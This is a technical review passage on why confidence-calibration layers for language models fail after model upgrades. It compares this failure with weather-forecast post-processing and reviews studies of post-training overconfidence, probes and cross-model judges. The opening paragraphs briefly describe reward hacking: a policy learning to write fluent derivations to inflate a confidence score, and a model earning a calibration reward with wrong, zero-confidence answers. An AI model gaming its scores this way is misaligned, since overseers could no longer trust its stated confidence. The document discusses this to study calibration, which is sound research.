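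Suppose a layer assigns 90% confidence to answers with a fluent derivation and 40% to hesitant ones, both figures are accurate, and the two kinds of answer are equally common. The model is then right 65% of the time. If the policy learns to write every answer fluently and nothing else changes, the layer assigns 90% to every answer, but the model is still right only 65% of the time. The layer's parameters have not changed, but the policy now depends on them, and the relationship the layer learned from past answers no longer holds.

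Damani and colleagues describe a related failure in earlier methods that rewarded calibration alone, where a model can earn the reward by giving wrong answers with zero confidence. A milder version arises when a system generates several answers and shows the one with the highest score, which favours answers whose confidence is too high. This selection leaves the model's weights unchanged, and the operator can correct for it by fitting the layer on answers selected in the same way. Training the model on the score is harder to repair, because refitting the layer on new graded answers would lower the 90% to 65%, but no map of that score could again separate right answers from wrong ones.

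## Why a correction goes wrong when the model beneath it changes

After a model upgrade, a correction layer keeps applying the success rates it learned from the old model. In weather forecasting, Vannitsem and colleagues list the effect of model changes on correction parameters among the main challenges of statistical correction.

### The error that an old layer adds

Let s be the raw confidence signal and g(s) the old model's chance of being right at that signal. A layer fitted on plenty of graded answers outputs g(s). Let h(s) be the new model's chance of being right at s, and let y be the mark for one of its answers, 1 or 0. Among the new model's answers with signal s, the old layer's average squared error is

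E[(g(s) − y)²] = E[(h(s) − y)²] + (g(s) − h(s))²

To see this, write g(s) − y as (g(s) − h(s)) + (h(s) − y) and square it. The cross term averages to zero because y averages h(s). The first term on the right is the error of the best possible map of s, since nobody who sees only s can do better than h(s). Averaging over all the signals that the new model produces gives

Brier score of old layer = Brier score of best map + average of (g(s) − h(s))²

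Suppose the old model was right 70% of the time when its confidence was 90%, so the layer converts 90% to 70%. The new model is right 88% of the time when its confidence is 90%. Its raw confidence is off by only 2 points, but the layer still converts it to 70%, which is off by 18 points.

| Answers with a stated 90% | Share right | Brier score, raw | Brier score, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 70% | 0.250 | 0.210 |
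| New model | 88% | 0.106 | 0.138 |

Switching the old layer off would have given the new model a score of 0.106, which is better than the 0.138 it gets with the layer on. An operator who compares only the corrected scores will see an improvement from 0.210 to 0.138 and may conclude that the layer still works. At any given signal, the old layer helps only if the new model's success rate is closer to the layer's output than to the raw confidence. In this example, the break-even success rate is 80%.

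A better model can also make the corrected Brier score worse in absolute terms. This happens when the layer outputs less than 50%, because a right answer then adds more to the score than a wrong one. On the law-school puzzles, for example, GPT-4o and o3 both had an average confidence in the eighties, but o3 was right far more often. If each model's confidence on every puzzle equaled its average, a layer that converts any confidence in the eighties to 36% would have a Brier score of about 0.23 on GPT-4o's answers and 0.40 on o3's.

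A rise in accuracy does not always break the layer. For example, an old model might give half its answers 90% confidence and get 70% of those right, and give the other half 60% confidence and get 40% of those right. Its accuracy is 55%, and a perfectly calibrated layer changes 90% to 70% and 60% to 40%. If a new model gives four fifths of its answers 90% confidence and the success rates at each level stay the same, accuracy rises to 64% and the layer remains perfectly calibrated. The layer can also fail when accuracy stays the same. If the success rates become 60% and 50% on equal halves, the new model is still right 55% of the time, but the layer is wrong by 10 points at both levels.

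The added error also depends on which signals the new model produces most often. If the old model rarely stated 99% and the new one often does, the map's correction at 99% is now used heavily but was fitted to very few graded answers.

### A weather upgrade, worked through

Demaeyer and Vannitsem (2019), in *Correcting for Model Changes in Statistical Postprocessing*, study the weather version of this failure with a correction simple enough to follow exactly. It is a form of MOS with one predictor. If y is the model's forecast and x is the observed value, the corrected forecast is

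α + βy, with β = σₓ/σᵧ and α = (mean of x) − β × (mean of y)

where σₓ and σᵧ are the standard deviations of reality and of the model. The coefficients give the corrected forecasts the same mean and spread as the observations. Both depend on the model's own mean and spread, so an upgrade that alters either one makes them out of date.

In their first example, reality and the forecast model each follow a random process:

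dx/dt = −λx + K + Qξ

Here ξ is random noise of strength Q, K is a constant push, and λ sets how quickly the variable returns towards its average. In the long run the mean is K/λ and the variance is Q²/(2λ).

For example, suppose x is in degrees, time is in days, and both reality and the model have λ = 1 and Q = 4. K is 10 for reality and 12 for the model, so the model is eventually 2 degrees too warm. Each forecast starts from a perfect observation, so the bias starts at zero and grows as 2(1 − e⁻ᵗ), reaching about 1.3 degrees after one day and 1.9 after three. At long range, β is 1 and α is −2.

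Now the weather service upgrades the model and corrects K to 10. The raw forecasts are no longer biased, but the old α still subtracts 2 degrees, so the corrected forecasts are 2 degrees too cold. If the upgrade removes only a fraction κ of the bias, the raw forecast is 2(1 − κ) degrees too warm and the corrected one is 2κ degrees too cold. The old correction therefore makes the forecasts less accurate once the upgrade removes more than half of the bias. The break-even point in the language model example was also halfway, at 80%, between 70% and 90%.

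The old coefficients can also make the spread wrong. If the old model's noise strength is 6 instead of 4, β is 0.67 and α is 2. After an upgrade that fixes both the bias and the noise, β should be 1 and α should be 0. The old coefficients would give forecasts with a mean of 8.7 degrees instead of 10 and a standard deviation of 1.9 instead of 2.8, so the forecasts would be too cold on average and vary too little.

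#### Calculating the new coefficients from the change itself

The usual way to find new coefficients is to run the new model on past dates. Demaeyer and Vannitsem instead compute them from the old model's forecasts and a mathematical description of the change. They use response theory, which predicts how the averages of a system shift under a small disturbance. If the old model is dy/dt = F(y), they write the new one as F(y) plus an extra term Ψ(y). Along each old forecast they then calculate the deviation δ that the extra term would cause:

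dδ/dt = F′(y)δ + Ψ(y), with δ = 0 at the start

The first term on the right describes how the old model's dynamics amplify or damp an existing deviation, and the second adds new deviation at each moment. Averaging over many past forecasts gives the shift in the mean and the variance, which determine the new α and β.

This calculation keeps only first-order effects, so it is reliable only for small changes. In the example where the upgrade fixes both bias and noise, the first-order estimate of the new mean is exact. But the variance falls from 18 to 8, while its first-order estimate is 2, which would make β twice as large as it should be. Adding the second-order terms gives exactly 8. If the upgrade removed only a tenth of each error, the first-order estimate of the variance would be 16.76, close to the true 16.82.

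Demaeyer and Vannitsem next tried the method on a toy atmosphere, a chaotic system with two layers of air flowing over a mountain and a valley, changing one parameter at a time. In one experiment, the friction between the layers was 0.10 in "reality", 0.12 in the old model and 0.11 in the new one. In the other, a cooling coefficient was 0.30, 0.33 and 0.315, respectively. Each upgrade halved the error in the parameter. Although these changes were small, the old coefficients failed completely to correct the new forecasts. This matches the simple example, in which the old correction has no benefit after an upgrade halves the bias.

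Up to about four days ahead, the coefficients from response theory did almost as well as those computed from the new model's own forecasts. Beyond that, a few forecasts produce enormous deviations, and the number of runs needed for a stable average grows exponentially. This mattered little here, because even the exact correction stopped improving the forecast after roughly four days.

The method requires a linearised version of the model and a formula for the change. Demaeyer and Vannitsem also acknowledge that running the new model on just 20 past cases gave good coefficients, so their method could not really compete with that simpler approach in this setting. For language models, the formula is usually unavailable. A customer may learn only that the version has changed. A developer can compare the old and new weights, but that comparison does not directly show how the new model's confidence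 relates to its correctness.

### Three kinds of change

An upgrade can affect the signal in three ways, and they differ in how much a new map can repair.

| Change | Example | What a new map of the same signal can restore |
|---|---|---|
| The signal is on a new scale | The new model says 95% wherever the old one said 90% | Calibration, with the ranking of answers unchanged |
| The signal relates differently to being right | Answers given 90% used to be right 70% of the time and are now right 88% of the time | Calibration, with a ranking that may be better or worse than before |
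| The signal disappears or changes meaning | All repeated samples agree, or the hidden states come from a new network | No ranking if the signal has gone. New hidden states need a new predictor |

A change of scale is the easiest to repair. Suppose every new score t equals c + ks, where s is the old score for the same answer and k is positive. If a + bs was correct in the Platt equation for the old model, then (a − bc/k) + (b/k)t is correct for the new one, so only the equation's two parameters need to change.

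When the relation to correctness changes, the new map may need a different shape and may also need to differ between topics. A real upgrade can change both the scale and the relation, and the average calibration error does not show how much each change contributes.

### What post-training does to calibration

Developers first pretrain a *base model* to predict text, then post-train it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, often using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). GPT-4 was an early prominent case of post-training damaging calibration. In 2023, OpenAI found that the model's probabilities matched its accuracy closely on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, before post-training but much less closely afterward. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a general pattern in which post-training harms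 calibration even when accuracy improves.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense measured the effect on MMLU for six newer open-weight models in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026). They read the probabilities each model assigned to the four options and compared the base version with the post-trained version in its usual chat format.

| Model | Accuracy, base → post-trained | ECE | Brier score |
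|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 69.1% | 0.07 → 0.17 | 0.17 → 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% → 79.3% | 0.06 → 0.11 | 0.12 → 0.14 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% → 73.0% | 0.04 → 0.24 | 0.17 → 0.25 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% → 83.2% | 0.04 → 0.14 | 0.11 → 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% → 58.1% | 0.06 → 0.42 | 0.20 → 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% → 74.5% | 0.10 → 0.25 | 0.14 → 0.24 |

After post-training, every model was more accurate but worse calibrated. A correction layer fitted on one of these base models would have had little to correct, so it would have left most of the post-trained version's overconfidence uncorrected. The size of the shift also varies too much between models for a correction fitted on one to work on another. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used P(True) as the signal, the ECE rose from 0.02 to 0.65 for Gemma 3 4B but only from 0.16 to 0.21 for Qwen3 4B.

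Most of the damage came from the training itself, which raised the ECE by 0.131 on average. The chat format added another 0.027. The format still matters for a correction layer because an operator can change it without changing the weights. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave post-trained models the same answer either as the model's own reply or as a suggestion from the user. When the answer appeared as the model's own, P(True) was 16 points higher on average, and confidence expressed in words such as "high" or "low" was 27 points higher. A layer fitted with one prompt layout can therefore be wrong for another.

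Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also review possible causes. The reward models used in RLHF often give confident responses higher scores, whether or not they are correct. Optimising for human preference can also concentrate probability on one answer, leaving less for others that may be right.

The effect extends beyond multiple choice. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested three post-trained models on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with free-text answers. With each model's average token probability as its confidence, the ECE was 0.17 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.34 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.21 for Olmo 2 7B. When the corresponding base models' token probabilities for the same answers were used instead, the ECE fell to 0.03, 0.11 and 0.03. The answers and their marks were identical in both cases, so the whole difference came from the confidence scores. Base models are not well calibrated everywhere,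 though, and on SQuAD, another set of questions, the same procedure still gave an ECE between 0.21 and 0.32.

Some of this damage looks like a change in the scale of the models' confidence. On TriviaQA, a single fitted temperature reduced the three post-trained models' ECE to 0.02, 0.09 and 0.03, but on MMLU it reduced Qwen2.5's ECE only from 0.26 to 0.23. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) fitted a separate temperature for each MMLU subject, which reduced the average ECE of Gemma 3 12B from 0.24 to 0.10. Rescaling therefore helps, but how much depends on the model and the questions.

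Luo and colleagues, like Tan and colleagues, use the base model as a reference for correcting the post-trained model. They also explain why keeping the old confidence does not work. Suppose that a base model is perfectly calibrated and an engineer makes the post-trained model report the same confidence on every question. Where the two models choose different answers, that confidence still describes the base model's answer. If they disagree on 20% of questions, and on those the base model is right 30% of the time and the post-trained model 60%, the post-trained model's average confidence is too low by 0.20 × (0.60 − 0.30), or 6 points.

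Further training can also improve calibration, and an old layer then makes corrections the new model no longer needs. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), a model trained with reinforcement learning had an ECE of 0.135, while supervised training reduced it to 0.034. On tasks with free-text answers, the supervised training used correct solutions the model had written itself. A layer fitted to lower the first model's confidence would make the second one underconfident, as in the 90% example. Reinforcement learning had also slightly reduced the ECE, but only because accuracy rose closer to the model's confidence.

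### When every sample agrees

Agreement between repeated answers can stop carrying any information. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) sampled ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. All ten answers had the same meaning on 40% of the questions according to a method based on shared words, and on 79% according to a method based on numerical representations of the text. On the questions where all ten agree, every answer receives the same agreement score, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5 and a correction layer cannot use the score to rank the answers.

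For Qwen3-14B, Liu found that all the samples agreed on 1.0% of questions before post-training and 28.5% after it. The effect depends heavily on the training recipe, so two upgrades that look similar from outside can change the signal by very different amounts. In one series of models, the rate rose from 0.0% for the base model to 1.5% after supervised training and 4.0% after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A model from another series, trained with both preference pairs and reinforcement learning, had a rate of only 0.5%.

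An old layer's output may not reveal this. If unanimous samples from the base model were rare and usually right, the layer will have learned to give them a high probability. After an upgrade like Qwen3-14B's, it would give the same high probability to the model's answers on more than a quarter of the questions, including those where the model repeats one misconception ten times. Refitting the layer would correct the average probability for this group, but ranking the answers within it needs another signal. Liu found that token entropy, which measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are, still had an AUROC of 0.603 on the affected questions, which is weak but better than chance.

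*Alignment is not free* (mlin4589, 2025), a blog post from the company Variance, reports such a loss in a commercial product, where a model upgrade eliminated the confidence signals the company had been using. The author suspected post-training, because OpenAI had found that it reduced GPT-4's calibration, but called this a hunch and wondered whether the behaviour was reproducible. As one company's account, the post doesn't establish how often upgrades cause such losses or why.

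### Hidden states after an upgrade

A hidden-state predictor is specific to one network because the order of the numbers it reads is partly arbitrary. Swapping two units in an ordinary layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. There is therefore no reason to expect two networks trained from different random starting points to store the same information in the same positions. Further training starts from a network's existing arrangement, so it harms the predictor less than replacing the network would.

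*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) tested predictors of correctness on successive versions of a model saved during pretraining. A predictor fitted after 200,000 steps still had an AUROC of about 0.75 on the final version. For a second model, Apertus 8B, predictors fitted on earlier versions scored between 0.716 and 0.768 on later ones. The paper concludes that the link between hidden states and correctness is an invariant property of the architecture. This goes further than the evidence, because all the versions in each test came from a single training run, and later versions could have inherited the link from earlier ones. Another type of predictor, built with small trainable additions to the network's weights, dropped from 0.67 to 0.56. A steady AUROC also does not show that the probabilities are still right.

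*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) suggests why a model change can upset calibration but leave ranking intact. It studies linear probes that use a weighted sum of activations to detect harmful requests. In four model families, a probe trained on the base model ranked requests about equally well on two later versions, even though the direction that encodes harmfulness had rotated by up to 35 degrees. After a 35-degree rotation, a probe fixed on the old direction still registers 82% (cos 35°) of any movement along the new one. If nothing else changed, its scores would keep their order but shrink towards the middle, so any map from score to probability would need refitting. The paper recommends recalibrating such probes in any case, because a threshold set on one dataset did not work on another.

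Refitting the probe does not always recover all of the lost performance. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), the score of a probe fitted on the base model fell from 0.864 to 0.714 during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. When the probe was refitted at each stage, the score still fell, but only to 0.792. About half of the loss therefore came from using an outdated probe, and refitting the same kind of probe on new labels would not have recovered the rest. The experiment does not show whether the information had left the hidden states or had only become harder for such a probe to read.

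The position in the text from which the predictor takes its input can also matter. *Represented but misread* (2026) used probes that recognise who wrote a passage, and compared models before and after post-training. The probes changed little at the tokens of the passage. But at the last position before the model answers, even probes fitted separately for each version often did worse after post-training; this happened in four of six model families on at least one set of texts. The result may not carry over to confidence, because the probes tested for authorship rather than correctness. However, many predictors of correctness use the end of an answer, and CoCal takes part of its input from the last token.

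*Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) notes that upgrades across vendors, sizes or architectures typically require new labels. The old predictor cannot run if the new model's hidden states have a different length, so the operator notices the problem at once. If the length is the same, the predictor still returns a number between 0 and 1 for every answer, and that number can look as plausible as before.

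## Corrections designed to work across different models

An upgrade breaks a correction that relies on the old model's particular errors. Engineers can reduce that reliance by fitting the correction on something the upgrade leaves unchanged. Weather services did this before they had MOS, using a method called *perfect prognosis*, or perfect prog. Vannitsem and colleagues cite a 1959 paper for the method.

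### Perfect prognosis

Perfect prognosis relates observations to other observations, rather than to a model's forecasts as MOS does. For example, weather balloons record the temperature 1,500 metres above a valley, and a thermometer records the temperature on the valley floor at the same moment. A regression on several years of these pairs gives the usual valley temperature for each temperature aloft. To forecast tomorrow's valley temperature, the weather service replaces the balloon reading in the equation with a numerical model's forecast of the temperature aloft. The method is called perfect prognosis because this step treats the model's forecast as if it were perfect.

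Suppose that the valley floor is 8 degrees warmer than the air aloft, so the perfect prognosis equation adds 8. The weather model's forecasts of the air aloft are 2 degrees too warm. A MOS equation fitted on those forecasts adds only 6, because it also removes the bias. The service then replaces the model with one that has no bias. On a day when the air aloft is 10 degrees and the valley floor is 18, the forecasts are:

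| | Forecast aloft | Perfect prognosis (+8) | Old MOS (+6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 12 | 20 | 18 |
| New model | 10 | 18 | 16 |

The perfect prognosis equation is correct after the upgrade because it describes the valley, which the upgrade did not change. It was wrong before the upgrade because its training data contained no forecasts and so could not show the model's bias, and the 2 degrees carried over in full to the valley forecast. The break-even point is again halfway, so perfect prognosis is the more accurate of the two if an upgrade removes more than half of the bias.

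The methods also treat random errors differently. Suppose that neither model has a bias, and that the temperature aloft varies around its average with a variance of 16. The old model's random errors also have a variance of 16, so half of the variation in its forecasts is error. MOS therefore multiplies each forecast's departure from the average by 16/(16 + 16) = 0.5. Perfect prognosis multiplies it by 1. If the new model's errors have a variance of only 4, the best multiplier becomes 16/(16 + 4) = 0.8. The mean squared errors are:

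| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect prognosis (× 1) | 16 | 4 |
| MOS fitted on the old model (× 0.5) | 8 | 5 |
| MOS fitted on the new model (× 0.8) | – | 3.2 |

When the forecast model improves, perfect prognosis benefits fully, while a model output statistics (MOS) equation fitted to the old model still gives the forecasts as little weight as before. But a MOS equation fitted to the model in use always has the lowest error.

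Wilson and Casati, in *Statistical Postprocessing of Operational NWP Output*, describe why the Canadian weather service switched between the two methods. It began with perfect prognosis forecasts of daily maximum and minimum temperature in the late 1960s. In 1986, while its numerical model was relatively stable, it introduced MOS, which it regarded as superior. Model changes then became more frequent, and a second operational model doubled the work and data storage that MOS required. The MOS wind forecasts had also worsened when the service ran the old equations on a new model. By 1989 the service had replaced all its MOS forecasts with perfect prognosis.

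Wilson and Casati also cite a 1988 study by Dallavalle, in which perfect prognosis gave better medium-range forecasts than MOS equations applied to a different version of the model from the one they were trained on. Canadian forecasters had another reason to prefer perfect prognosis for forecasts several days ahead, because MOS forecasts move towards the average as the model's errors grow. This reduces their squared error but makes them less useful for warning of unusual weather.

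For wind, the Canadian researchers combined the two approaches by fitting perfect prognosis equations and then tuning them on a small sample of forecasts from the latest model. The tuned forecasts were better than the older MOS forecasts by about 1.5 knots in speed and 7 to 10 degrees in direction. After a model change, the service could run the untuned equations until it had enough data to tune them again. But the equations tuned in 1989 stayed in operation until 2000, through several model changes. Wilson and Casati think their quality must have declined, although no forecasters complained. By the mid-1990s, the other perfect prognosis forecasts had become poor enough, especially at short range, that the service developed an updateable form of MOS to replace many of them.

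Even perfect prognosis depends partly on a model. Its equations often use *analyses*, gridded estimates of the atmosphere's state that combine observations with a short model forecast. Where observations are sparse, an analysis mostly reflects the model, so the fitted equations also reflect that model's typical behaviour.

Whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on which model wrote it. For example, any model that gives 1494 as the year of the Treaty of Tordesillas is right. A judge that could answer every question correctly could therefore assess any model's output without being refitted after an upgrade. On questions that a real judge can't answer, it has to estimate how often the model gets such questions right, and that rate can change with the model.

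### Confidence from a second model

In 2023, outside users could not see the token probabilities of GPT-4 or Claude 1.3. *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar, 2023) took the answer from one of these closed models and the confidence from Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model. The confidence was the probability that Llama 2 assigned to its own answer to the same question, even if the closed model had answered differently. The paper tested this on twelve question sets and also tried a weighted average of Llama 2's probability and the closed model's stated confidence.

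| Source of the answers | Accuracy | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, Llama 2's probability | AUROC, weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 58.1% | 0.514 | 0.708 | 0.709 |
| Claude 1.3 | 65.5% | 0.637 | 0.671 | 0.687 |
| GPT-4 | 73.5% | 0.646 | 0.657 | 0.699 |

The method works because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another. GPT-4's right answers correlated more strongly with those of Llama 2 70B (0.39) than with those of the smaller Llama 2 13B (0.19), and the larger model was also the better source of confidence. For GPT-4, Llama 2's probability alone was only slightly better than GPT-4's stated confidence. Combining the two helped more because GPT-4 gave half of its answers the same confidence, 90%. Giving Llama 2's probability a weight of 0.1% was enough to break those ties and raised the AUROC to 0.692.

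Changing the closed model doesn't affect this signal, because Llama 2 still gives the same probability to the same question. But the signal also stays the same if the new model has learned the answer. In the table, Llama 2's probability ranks answers less well as the closed model becomes more accurate. It also estimates Llama 2's own chance of being right, so an operator still needs graded answers from the closed model to turn it into a calibrated probability.

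Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*, avoided internal activations in another way, by fitting a logistic regression on features obtained just by querying a model. Their question-answering tests covered Flan-UL2, Llama 13B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4. A regression fitted for one model also worked on others without refitting, as long as the questions came from the same dataset. These were different models in use at about the same time, so the test did not cover successive versions of one model.

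### A judge trained on many models' answers

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) found little sign that a model has private knowledge of its own mistakes that an outside correction would miss. They trained Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B to predict whether Llama's answers were right. Qwen predicted better, with an AUROC of 0.875 to Llama's 0.788, probably because it knew more of the answers. When neither model could see Llama's answers, their AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.753 and 0.747.

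Xiao and colleagues then trained a single judge, Qwen3-8B, on graded answers to MMLU questions, about 10,000 from each of eight models in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The judge is given the question, the answering model's name and that model's full response. The judge's confidence is the probability it assigns to "yes" when asked whether the response is correct. The researchers tested it on new MMLU questions answered by two models not in the training data.

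| Source of confidence | Phi-3-mini, ECE | Phi-3-mini, AUROC | Qwen3-32B, ECE | Qwen3-32B, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own P(True) | 0.042 | 0.643 | 0.074 | 0.861 |
| Judge trained on that model | 0.026 | 0.853 | 0.022 | 0.876 |
| General judge | 0.017 | 0.876 | 0.029 | 0.877 |

The general judge was better than the specialised one for Phi-3-mini and about as good for Qwen3-32B. It had not seen Phi-3-mini's model family in training. Its training data did include Qwen3-8B, a smaller model from the same series as Qwen3-32B, so the Qwen3-32B comparison tested a change in size more than a change in version.

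Changing the kind of question caused more problems than changing the model. On TriviaQA, the judge trained on MMLU ranked answers as well as one trained on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.896 against 0.895, but it was less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.105 against 0.023. Refitting only the final map, on 5% of the TriviaQA data (about 700 graded answers), reduced the ECE to 0.031.

Much of what the judge learns seems to be independent of the model that wrote the answer. In one test, Xiao and colleagues showed the judge the question but only the chosen option from the response, so that it could not recognise a model by its writing style. Removing the model's name as well reduced the AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847. But hiding the rest of the response did make the predictions less accurate, so a change in writing style could affect the judge even if the new model is right just as often.

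A judge of this size takes about an eighth of a second per answer, far longer than a predictor that uses hidden states, but it can run on a new model's answers immediately.

### Predicting the correction for a new task

Temperature scaling normally needs graded answers from the task at hand. Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, trained a small network to predict the temperature from the questions alone. For each question xₙ, the network ψ reads the language model's hidden state φ(xₙ) and outputs a temperature. The average over the N questions in the task becomes the temperature for the whole task:

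T = (1/N) Σ ψ(φ(xₙ))

The Thermometer network was trained on graded answers from 56 of the 57 MMLU subjects and tested on the remaining one, with each subject left out in turn. For Llama 2 Chat 7B, Thermometer lowered the average expected calibration error from 0.260 to 0.078. A single temperature fitted on the other 56 subjects gave 0.119, and one fitted on the test subject's own graded answers gave 0.062. Thermometer did better than a temperature fitted on the new subject's graded answers when there were fewer than about thirty of them.

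These tests used a new subject but kept the same language model. Shen and colleagues also applied the temperatures predicted from the 7B version of Llama 2 Chat to the 13B and 70B versions, and calibration improved there too. Mismatched hidden states are not a problem here because only the temperature, a single number, is passed to the larger models. But this method assumes that the larger models are about as overconfident as the 7B model. That may well be true within one family, but it is a risky assumption for a model that was trained differently.

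Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, instead estimate the correction from the labelled examples that users often include in a prompt to show a model how to classify a text. At each example, the operator can record which label the model would have chosen, and how confidently, before it reads the right one. CalibFormer, a small network with 610,000 parameters, uses this short history of right and wrong predictions to estimate the chance that the model's next prediction is right.

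Dhar and colleagues trained CalibFormer on three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b) and ten tasks. They tested it on four other models and eight other tasks, although Gemini 2.5 Flash was tested on only four of these. With randomly chosen examples in the prompt, the average ECE was:

| Model | Uncorrected | Temperature fitted on the examples | CalibFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.257 | 0.091 | 0.072 |
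| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.209 | 0.076 | 0.055 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.122 | 0.082 | 0.045 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.102 | 0.073 | 0.049 |

Most of the improvement comes from having the examples rather than from the network's design, since a temperature fitted on the same examples achieves much of it. In a separate comparison, CalibFormer had an average ECE of 0.054, and a logistic regression on summary statistics of the same history had 0.057. CalibFormer can slightly worsen calibration when a model is already well calibrated. On one set of Amazon reviews, it raised Qwen3.5-9B's ECE from 0.049 to 0.054, and from 0.043 to 0.063 when the examples resembled the test question. The method works only for classification, because free text has no fixed list of labels to compare.

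Qwen3.5-9B is a later release in the same line as Qwen3-8B, so this result comes closest to testing a successor. But every prompt to CalibFormer includes graded predictions from the new model. CalibFormer reuses its procedure for estimating a correction and applies it to those predictions to estimate a new one.

### Tests on later versions of the same model

In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) asked whether a confidence estimator can remain calibrated as a model learns. They used Olmo 3 and Marin, open models whose developers publish versions saved during pretraining. On early versions, they trained an *adapter*, a small set of additional weights that makes the model state its confidence from 0 to 9. They then attached the same adapter to later versions. For Olmo 3, the early versions were 10% to 30% through pretraining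 and the later ones 40% to 100%.

A good overall score could be misleading here, because later versions still correctly answer most questions that an early version gets right. Wang and colleagues therefore also built *knowledge contrast sets*, which contain only questions that one version answers correctly and another answers incorrectly. An estimator that uses only the question gives both versions the same confidence, so it cannot do better than chance on such a set. The table shows AUROC on trivia questions. "Copied" means that later versions reuse an early version's confidence in its own answers.

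| Model | All questions: copied | All questions: old adapter | All questions: new adapter | Contrast set: old adapter | Contrast set: new adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.839 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.748 | 0.795 |
| Marin 8B | 0.830 | 0.834 | 0.901 | 0.806 | 0.840 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.832 | 0.860 | 0.898 | 0.688 | 0.827 |

Copied confidence scored above 0.8 on the full sets, even though it used nothing from the later versions, and 0.5 on the contrast sets. For Marin 8B, the old adapter was hardly better than copying on the full set. For Olmo 3 32B, the old adapter scored 0.038 lower than a new one on all questions, but 0.139 lower on those where the model's knowledge had changed. An operator who checks an old correction layer only on a general set of questions could therefore miss its failure on the questions the upgrade affected.

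Training one adapter on several early versions of a model raised the AUROC on the contrast set from 0.642 to 0.806 for Marin 8B, but made no difference for Olmo 3 7B. Wang and colleagues argue that many different confidence estimators fit a single version equally well, but only some of them rely on features that survive further training. Training on several versions makes the adapter more likely to learn those features.

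Transfer also depended on direction. With Olmo 3 7B, an adapter trained at 10% of pretraining had an AUROC of 0.870 on the final version, but one trained on the final version had an AUROC of only 0.671 on the 10% version. This may be because features present early in training tend to remain, while those that develop later are missing from earlier versions.

Wang and colleagues also tested the general judge that Xiao and colleagues had trained on TriviaQA. On the contrast set for Olmo 3 7B, it was about as good as an adapter trained on the later versions. It fell well behind for Marin 8B and Olmo 3 32B, where the judge's underlying model, Qwen3-8B, more often could not answer the question correctly itself. A fixed judge can therefore last only so long if the policy model keeps improving, because the policy model will eventually answer many questions that the judge cannot check.

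The tests of transfer differ in what they held out and in what they still required from the new model:

| Study | New in the test | Needed from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Shrivastava and colleagues | Every closed model, as Llama 2 had no training on their answers | Answers, and stated confidence for the average |
| Pedapati and colleagues | Other models, on the same dataset | Responses to queries |
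| Xiao and colleagues | One new family and one larger model, on new MMLU questions; separately, a new dataset | Written answers |
| Shen and colleagues | Each subject in turn; separately, larger models from the same family | Output scores, and hidden states from the original model |
| Dhar and colleagues | Four models and eight tasks | Token probabilities and labelled examples |
| Wang and colleagues | Later versions from the same pretraining run | Access to the weights |

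None of these studies fits a correction layer on one public release and applies it, unchanged and without new graded answers, to the release that replaced it. Ni and colleagues moved CoCal's predictors between policies, but those policies all came from further training of one model. The evidence for transfer is therefore strongest for models of similar ability and for small steps in training, and weakest for cases where a vendor replaces a model with a stronger one, which is the change operators face most often.

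### Old methods on AI weather models

Weather services are now moving from physical simulations to neural networks that learn from past weather, which is a larger change than an ordinary upgrade. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' neural network, AIFS, has been operational since February 2025. In *Post-processing improves accuracy of Artificial Intelligence weather forecasts*, Trotta, Johnson and colleagues (2025) tested whether the Australian Bureau of Meteorology's existing correction system, IMPROVER, would work on AIFS forecasts.

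Researchers used IMPROVER to correct AIFS forecasts of temperature, dew point (a measure of humidity) and wind speed. They left its settings unchanged and only converted the data to a grid that the software could read. They did the same with forecasts from the European Centre's high-resolution physical model and its ensemble, and scored all the forecasts at 569 Australian weather stations over about 16 weeks, from April to July 2024. IMPROVER improved the AIFS forecasts about as much as it improved those from the physical models. In some cases, a corrected forecast was as accurate as an uncorrected one made more than a day closer to the event.

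This result concerns the method, not the fitted coefficients, because AIFS had its own coefficients from the start. IMPROVER calculates its bias correction separately for each grid point and forecast range, using each model's own errors over the previous 30 days. It then corrects the probabilities by sorting the same 30 days of forecasts into seven bins, comparing the average forecast probability in each bin with the observed frequency, and joining the seven points with straight lines. Trotta and colleagues left the first month out of their results because IMPROVER did not yet have a full 30 days of AIFS forecasts.

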